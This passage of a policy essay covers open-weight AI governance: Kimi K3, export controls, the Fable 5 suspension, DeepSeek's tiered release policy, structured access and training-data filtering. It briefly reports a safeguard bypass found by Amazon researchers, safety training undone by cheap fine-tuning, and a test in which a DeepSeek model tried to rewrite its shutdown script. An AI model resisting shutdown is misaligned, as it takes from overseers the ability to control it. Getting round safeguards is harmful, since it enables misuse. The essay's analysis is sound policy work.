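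The comparison also has to reflect what an attacker can actually get. The public gets the American models with safeguards, which UK AISI and CAISI switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Kimi K3 appears to add no danger compared with the models tested this way, but for someone the safeguards would stop, the more relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through the simulated network.

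### The July letter

The release of Kimi K3 turned this into a political argument, because some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging the government not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 by 27 July (PPC Land) and 235 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

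Much of the signatories' case is economic. With open weights, a small business or university can adapt an advanced model without training its own, and can use a cheap model for easy work instead of paying for the best one every time. Customers can switch suppliers and keep what they have built. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and much of the American government's systems.

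They also argue that openness can make AI safer. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Outside researchers can find weaknesses in a model they can examine. Relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and those models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and keeping their weights private did not prevent the attack. A closed model can also become an open one if someone steals or leaks its weights, as happened with LLaMA. But a company that runs a dangerous system can at least shut it down.

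Finding and fixing flaws protects people less with open-weight models than with open-source software. Software users want flaws repaired because the flaws could hurt them. If someone finds that a model can help design a weapon, honest users may install a safer version, but a person who wants the weapon will keep the old one. Outside research on open models can still improve safeguards for future models.

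### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei explained why in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control over their technology.

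He thought a ban on American companies using Chinese models would be pointless as a safety measure, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. The ban also would not address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government would use very powerful AI for military dominance or repression, because such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret.

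Amodei disagreed with the signatories, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take several years even if everything went well.

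He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation. He admitted that testing would need to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

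The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accused Anthropic of talking down cheaper competitors. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and cloud companies rent out machines to run them on. OpenAI signed the letter but, according to The Decoder, was reportedly still lobbying against open weights. These motives are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they are not evidence about whether biology favours attackers.

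Both sides want models tested, and they differ mostly over what should happen while the evidence is uncertain. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This can be sensible for a closed model, because the company can respond when something goes wrong. But an open model is already on other people's computers by the time its harm has been demonstrated. This is a strong argument for testing before release, at least for abilities that could kill large numbers of people, but a much weaker one for restricting models whose likely harms are small or easy to repair.

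### What Washington has done

The American government has moved back and forth on whether to test open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for review. On 4 August officials told the leading companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models.

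The US government has not treated open-weight models as a restricted technology. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). By mid-October, the government had not put Chinese developers of open-weight models on its export blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

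The US government has acted most firmly to restrict the supply of computing power. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad because they cannot buy them. Suppliers will need permission to sell such chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power, roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences.

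The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation mentions this in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* and calls the rule overdue, but says everything will depend on enforcement. The rule could make the next such model slower or more expensive to train, but it does nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. It also affects Chinese companies' closed models as much as their open ones.

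### What Beijing has done

China's leaders have promoted open models. At a conference in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source. Three months later, on 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on some of the technology behind those models.

China's draft export controls would require a company to get a licence before exporting the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any of three thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists these as at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, and a world top-ten ranking for certain capabilities. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure or government systems.

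ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. Developers could keep a model just under the parameter limit. Size is also only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained for hacking could be more harmful than a large one trained to translate novels.

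The draft may restrict open models less than it appears to. It exempts technology already public through open-source release, and some open-source exports might get automatic approval. Foreigners could also keep using a controlled model through an app or online service. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The rules were still a draft on 20 November, but exporters of the listed technologies already have to register with the commerce ministry.

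The rules serve a partly commercial purpose. China has used the same list to protect its lead in rare earths and battery materials, and a licence for model weights would also protect intellectual property. The rules could therefore hold back a valuable but harmless model and allow a dangerous one that falls below the thresholds.

Chinese companies have since become more cautious. Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed export ban. If the changes continue, the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models could widen again, even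 if Chinese developers fall no further behind in what they can build.

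## Who checks those who control access?

When Alibaba keeps a model's weights to itself, or the US government refuses a licence to export chips, a few executives or officials decide what millions of other people may use. Every restriction gives somebody this power. If the power does more harm than the technology would have done, restriction makes the world less safe even when it succeeds in limiting access.

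### The costs Bostrom accepts

Bostrom discusses the dangers of strong policing and global governance only briefly because he thinks people already know them well. He warns that better tools of social control could help despots survive a rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could lose the protection of anonymity. Even under a fairly benign government, people who thought everything they said was on record might stick to bland, safe opinions.

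Conformity could also make the system worse at preventing disasters. Bostrom wants whistleblowers to report dangerous research, but a scientist who has learned to avoid controversy is less likely to contradict a laboratory director or a ministry.

He also worries that a world government would be a single point of failure. Today, citizens of a badly run country can see from its neighbours that other arrangements work better, and some can leave. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. A world government would also be further from ordinary people than national governments are, so it could more easily drift from what they want.

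### A surveillance system on standby

Bostrom still sees a case for building something like his High-tech Panopticon in advance, in case a weapon that is easy to make appears with little warning. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes a critic who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police can activate only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for years, but a later government could use the cameras without warrants.

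He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by removing the need for a careless one begun in a panic. American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gives him some support. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks. The National Security Agency later relied on one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned of this only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, said it had found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference.

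But the phone records programme also shows how Bostrom's proposed safeguard of requiring several parties' consent could fail. A special court had approved the programme and members of Congress had known about it, yet it ran for years without public debate. Requiring more parties to consent helps only if they are willing to refuse, and a government that can replace them all effectively controls the decision alone.

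### Could a world government cause the catastrophe?

Some defenders of political liberty and technological progress, which they call Enlightenment values, think a government able to stop every black ball would itself be likely to cause a catastrophe. States have killed far more people than terrorists have. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, and by some estimates the Mongol conquests killed more than 10 per cent of everyone alive, though neither reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population.

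These critics point out that a government charged with preventing every disaster for centuries would have to stay in power that long. It would have reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats when things went badly and suppress inventions that might enrich a rival group. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild one, and his Panopticon would need AI software that watched everyone on Earth.

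They also point out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not want to. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels instead of taxing them, because the subsidies help well-organised groups while everyone else shares the cost. A world government could spread such costs over billions more people, each with even less reason to object.

This is a strong argument against a permanent world state with sweeping powers, but a weak one against a treaty on DNA screening. The critics largely agree and see some value in international monitoring of the most dangerous technologies.

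Concentrated power is a risk to weigh against other risks. Suppose there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year, without a world government, that a catastrophe would devastate civilisation. Over a century the chance would be about 9.5 per cent. If a world government cut the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.02 per cent, but had a 0.05 per cent chance each year of becoming a murderous tyranny, the combined risk over the century would be 6.8 per cent. If the yearly chance of tyranny were 0.1 per cent, the combined risk would be 11.3 per cent. Whether a world government reduces the total risk can therefore depend on a small change in the probability of tyranny, which nobody knows. The calculation also gives the two disasters equal weight, although a tyranny with no rivals might last much longer than a pandemic.

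Government inaction could also endanger liberty. If a few cities were destroyed, frightened voters might accept mass detention, so a modest restriction that prevented the first attack could protect free institutions as well as lives.

The critics would rather speed up invention than police it. They assume that every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a vaccine for a new pathogen, and argue that the antidote is more likely to arrive in time if more inventors work at once. The gain may be small. If 100 inventions, including a weapon and its antidote, arrive one at a time in random order, there is a 50 per cent chance that the antidote comes first. If they arrive in batches of ten, the chance that the antidote comes before the weapon or in the same batch rises only to about 55 per cent.

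Faster progress could help more by shortening the wait for an antidote that arrives after the weapon. If a weapon carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, cutting the wait from ten years to five would reduce the total risk from about 18 per cent to 10 per cent. But faster progress would also bring the next weapon sooner, and medical trials and vaccine factories might not speed up as much as research.

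### Whose security?

Even a narrow restriction may serve some people better than others. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that measures to protect humanity could in practice be carried out by a "global security elite" that extends existing hierarchies. They are responding to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who wanted governments to make human survival a goal of security policy. Security scholars have long observed that leaders who describe something as a threat to survival can justify exceptional measures that the public would otherwise reject.

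Hobson and Corry doubt that this way of thinking can be safely extended from the nation to the species. Somebody has to speak for humanity, and it will probably be whoever is already powerful. People have committed a great deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats, such as an army at the border, from risks, which are conditions in which harm could one day happen. A government that tries to remove every such condition will always find more to control.

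Cremer and Kemp similarly object to a small group of experts defining catastrophe for everyone else. Hobson and Corry's article is a short commentary without a detailed case study, but the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty fits their description fairly well, even though it also protects countries without the bomb. An engineered pandemic would also reach countries that had no say in the rules, and it might do the most damage where health services were weakest. That is a reason to have biosecurity rules and to give those countries a say in them.

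### How Washington switched off Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon warned the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

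On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

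The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither settles whether someone who asks a model a question and gets an answer has received an export.

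The user never gets the model's weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but he wrote before the letter became public. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

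The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the bypass uncovered as minor and already known. The company later reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion and ran the tests itself.

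The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests from ordinary users more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

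Because Fable 5 was a closed model, Anthropic could withdraw it within hours and bring it back later. This would have been a great advantage if the model had been as dangerous as the government feared, and nobody could have done the same with Kimi K3. But the government ordered the withdrawal without publishing its evidence, when Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. His reaction gave people a reason to suspect that the order was political, though it does not show that it was.

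Some secrecy was reasonable, since publishing a way round a model's safeguards could help attackers. But the government could have published its legal reasoning and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, said the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

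Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a proper process. Amodei had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, provided there were protections against political favouritism. So Anthropic objected only to how the government had used this power.

Anthropic had been a gatekeeper too. It chose partners for Mythos 5, decided which requests Fable 5 would refuse, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Outsiders had tested the safeguards, but American law did not require Anthropic to get outside approval for these choices.

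### Countries that depend on foreign models

Customers abroad, who had no vote in Washington, lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes this as a once niche concern that is now a widely shared priority.

Open weights offer a partial solution. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. So more than half of the 40 relied at least partly on another developer's decision to publish its weights.

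Published weights are permanent, which reassures countries that fear losing access. But this applies only to models that are already public, and the strongest of those are mostly Chinese. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October analysis from the American think tank CNAS (2026), treats Beijing's draft export controls as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Nine days before Xi Jinping praised open source in July, Reuters had already reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to stop the companies from releasing such models publicly.

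Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses using Chinese models could face uncertainty over future releases. A business that could access the next version only through a Chinese provider's online service would be in the same position as Fable 5's customers in June.

Beijing says its planned AI export controls would keep AI safe and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk reports that this is the first time the commerce ministry has made exporters register while a revision of its export list is still a draft. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. Even if China never carries out the threat, it can gain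 influence, because a government that relies on Chinese models may hesitate to offend Beijing.

The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. The new dependency would be less strict, because a downloaded model, unlike a cancelled service, keeps working after a dispute. But a country that could get no new models would soon fall behind.

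A country could escape both dependencies by training its own frontier model, if it could afford the computing power. If more countries did this, Washington and Beijing would each have less control over everyone else. But more governments could then release a dangerous model on their own judgement, which would make the unilateralist's curse worse. Several countries could reduce both problems by building a model together and agreeing in advance how they would decide whether to release it.

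### What outside checkers can see, compel and publish

By late 2026 there were several outside checks on the leading AI companies, and most of them depended on the companies' cooperation.

| Check | Can a company refuse it? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| **US government testing under Anthropic's June promise** | Yes | Not by itself |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Yes | Only if the company agrees |
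| **Illinois's required audits** | Not if the law covers it | Not through the audit alone |
| **European Commission** | Not for models on the EU market | Yes, within the EU |
| **White House accord** | Yes | No legal power |

After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. CAISI had already tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may well have thought so, but Anthropic's summary is much weaker evidence than a report from CAISI would be.

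Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company. Amodei proposed them in September and committed Anthropic to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. They could see how the company trains its models and uses them before release, which testers who receive only a finished model would miss. But evaluators who depend on the company for access may be slow to criticise it. Their independence will depend on who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish without its permission.

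An Illinois law requires the companies it covers to undergo audits. Auditors usually compare what a company did with a set standard. This can expose a broken promise, but if the standard is the company's own safety policy, a company that promised very little could pass easily. For an open-weight model, an audit after release would come too late.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may face embarrassment but will not have violated a law. It also does not limit the government's own power, so it would not have prevented a sudden order like the one in June.

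The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the five. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to a model, including its source code. It can also tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

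The AI Act also limits the Commission. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before the June order took effect. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little about what its evaluators find. The Commission also can't delete copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and its powers cover only the European market.

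The public has a small role in these checks. Elected legislators passed the Illinois and European laws, and the AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society groups. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about its developer. But none of the five checks gives ordinary residents a role like the one they had on the Cambridge review board. When Washington suspended Fable 5, the public learned about the reasons mostly from a leaked letter, press reports and Anthropic's statements.

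## Can restriction and openness be combined?

Outside checks on AI companies mostly let the company or its government choose who may use a model. Several schemes try to change that choice so that most people keep most of the benefits while only a few have access to the most dangerous abilities. The schemes differ in what they restrict, who gets access, who decides, who can check the decision, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

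### Release by capability tier

One compromise is to publish weak models freely and treat strong ones with more care. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 paper by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Developers could keep publishing most models. If a model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science, researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it under security rules. Medical archives such as UK Biobank already vet researchers this way before sharing data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for experimenting with a model without receiving its weights.

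The downloads are the riskier part of this plan. If 500 approved researchers each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92 per cent. Meta's LLaMA leaked in much this way. A sandbox looks better for the most dangerous models because its users never receive the weights, although somebody has to pay to run it and researchers can do only what it allows.

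*Beyond the Binary* proposes that public AI safety institutes develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model meets a defined standard.

Common thresholds matter because developers who judge risk on their own reach very different conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That summer, anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons risk, and Anthropic had not published its tests, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

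The institutes may not agree with one another either. Britain's concentrates on frontier AI, while Singapore's appears to focus more on particular applications. *Beyond the Binary* also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek adopted its own tiered scheme on 3 December 2026, when it published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The company became known for giving its models away and still treats open weights as its default, but it now has written conditions for withholding them.

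The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with what other developers already offer. The rules below come from *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A "red line" is a danger the developer treats as unacceptable.

| Level | How capable the model is | Conditions for publishing its weights |
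|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
| **L2** | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails, with a staged release as an option |
| **L3** | At or above the world frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows and records an adequate safety margin |

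DeepSeek approves models separately for its website and for download, so customers may be able to use a model online that they can never install. This makes sense because DeepSeek can correct only the online version later. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek can't show a safety margin, it can delay the release, offer a different model or remove some abilities.

DeepSeek's planned tests are also sensible. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the company will test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched off. Testing only with those protections on can miss most of a problem. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried in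 12 per cent of cases with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent with them off.

One weakness of the levels, however, is that they compare a model with its rivals instead of with a fixed amount of danger. Whenever another company publishes a stronger open model, the ceiling for L1 rises. A model could also go from L3 in January to L2 by the summer only because American companies had released something better, even though it would be as dangerous as before. The red-line analysis supplies a fixed standard for L2 and L3, but the published rules don't require it for L1. Comparing models with their rivals builds the marginal-risk argument into company policy, along with the problem that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

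### Who judges the safety margin?

DeepSeek calls its policy on systemic AI risk an internal framework, and its own ethics committee both carries out and supervises the policy, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). DeepSeek has to record the safety margin for an L3 model in its internal records, which the public may never see.

The red lines also leave plenty of room for judgement. DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert opinion and an international discussion that is only beginning, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. That fairly describes the state of the science, but a company with a popular model ready to launch has a strong incentive to be reassured by its own experts.

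A company can also change its mind about openness. According to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company would open even its strongest models. The remark comes from Russian retellings of the meeting, so the wording may be unreliable. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek's position changed within five months and could change back as quickly.

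The policy is still an improvement on what Chinese developers usually do. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. A written rule at least gives outsiders a standard to hold DeepSeek to, particularly if the company publishes the results of its unfiltered tests along with the weights.

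### Structured access

Structured access lets people use an AI system without downloading it. Toby Shevlane named the approach in *Structured Access* (2022), when AI researchers were mostly arguing about whether to publish a model or keep it secret. He proposed that developers instead let users interact with models in a controlled way, at arm's length. The developer has to limit what users can do with the system and prevent them from removing those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. He thought online services were the best way to do both.

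Most commercial AI now works roughly like this. In 2026, companies also began to give different customers access to different abilities. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave the model, through its Project Glasswing programme, to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

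Anthropic then applied the idea to its products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, as are their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has done something similar within a single model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that group.

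Sorting customers is useful because harmful requests are hard to tell from honest ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests about software security, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and 1 per cent of the others will block 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 honest ones. About 99 in every 100 blocked requests will therefore be honest. If the company knows which customers are honest security researchers, it can remove the filter for them and keep it for everyone else.

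But the company decides who those people are, and it will tend to know large customers best. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the help just as much. Even Hugging Face, a sizable, well-known company, had its requests blocked during an emergency. An outside body could vet applicants instead, or at least hear appeals from people a company has refused.

Structured access makes mistakes easier to correct, although a company can't take back what a customer has already learned, such as a working method of attack. The company can also lose control if someone steals the weights or gets around the safeguards with a trick like the one Amazon's researchers found for Fable 5.

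### What a head start buys

To benefit from early access, a defender has to find a flaw, tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a fix and persuade users to install it. A better model makes only the first step much faster, although AI can also help programmers write the fix.

An invented example shows why the length of the head start matters. Suppose defenders need two months to find the flaws and write the fixes, and each month after that, half of the computers still exposed install the fixes.

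| Attackers get a comparable model after | Computers still exposed |
|---|---|
| **2 months** | 100 per cent |
| **4 months** | 25 per cent |
| **5 months** | 12.5 per cent |
| **7 months** | 3 per cent |

Most recent estimates put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. In this example, a seven-month gap leaves one-eighth as many computers exposed as a four-month gap. Real organisations install fixes less uniformly. Some do it the same day, while others run machines that nobody has updated for years and would gain little from a longer head start.

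Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A hospital that ignores the update may be in more danger after the fix comes out than before. Defenders can reduce this risk by quietly fixing the most important systems before publishing the fix.

Defenders' head start lasts from when they get access until attackers get something comparable by any route. Anthropic can choose when to release its own model, but not when Z.AI or Moonshot publishes one. Early access therefore provides a limited period of safety, which companies and governments have to use for repairs. This period is usually too short for biology.

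### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tiered release and structured access are both meant for models that already have a dangerous ability. A developer can instead try to keep the ability out of the model, and then give the weights to everybody. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is not enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

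Filtering removes dangerous documents earlier, before training begins. Researchers from AISI, the open-model group EleutherAI and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025).

The researchers filtered the documents in two stages. A quick search first flagged documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology. A small AI model then sorted the flagged documents into those to keep and those to remove, so that an ordinary article mentioning a virus could stay. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

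The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. The best filtered models showed little knowledge of the dangerous biology but did about as well as the unfiltered ones at unrelated tasks. To test how long this would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training.

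This would stop a casual user, who is unlikely to own 300 million tokens of text about biological weapons, but it might not stop a government. The attack needed only about 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training, which used about 550 billion tokens. Someone with the right documents and modest computing power could teach the model a great deal.

Users can also get around filtering more easily by putting dangerous information in the prompt, which the study found a filtered model could still use. For example, someone who has found the right scientific papers can ask the model to explain them. So filtering is most useful against someone who doesn't know what to look for, and less useful once a model can search the internet by itself.

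Other developers have tried similar approaches. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering had cut a model's margin over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction by about a third, without harming its useful abilities. OpenAI filtered some of this material from its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before releasing them that August, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make it, and concluded that the result was still weaker than its closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do in biology. This is the right kind of test, but OpenAI was judging its own product.

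Nobody knows how well filtering works in a very large model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A more capable model may be able to infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that no developer would want to remove.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised, so a developer can remove papers on making a virus more transmissible from the training data without damaging a model that mostly writes letters or analyses spreadsheets. The developer could then release the filtered model's weights publicly. Virologists would lose some help, but the developer could offer them an unfiltered version online after checking who they are.

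Hacking draws on much more ordinary skills. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to understand the program, notice what its author overlooked and write code of its own. The same abilities make it a good programmer. Removing examples of working attacks from the training data could slow attackers down a little, but removing everything that helps a hacker would remove most of what people want from a coding model.

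Filtering also has an unusual advantage for oversight, because although the developer decides what to leave out, anybody can test the finished model without asking for access. Independent biologists could therefore catch a careless developer, but too late to recover the copies already released. It makes sense to remove borderline material, since a developer that removes too much can publish a better-informed model later.

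### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restricting open models can make their use harder to oversee. Some people who lose access will use the models secretly, some will depend on foreign online services, and some will turn to suppliers in countries with weaker rules. A government that restricts models may then know less about the danger it wanted to reduce.

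He is particularly concerned about countries that cannot train their own models. A 2024 study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those have the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. For most other countries, downloading someone else's weights is one of the few ways to have a model they control.

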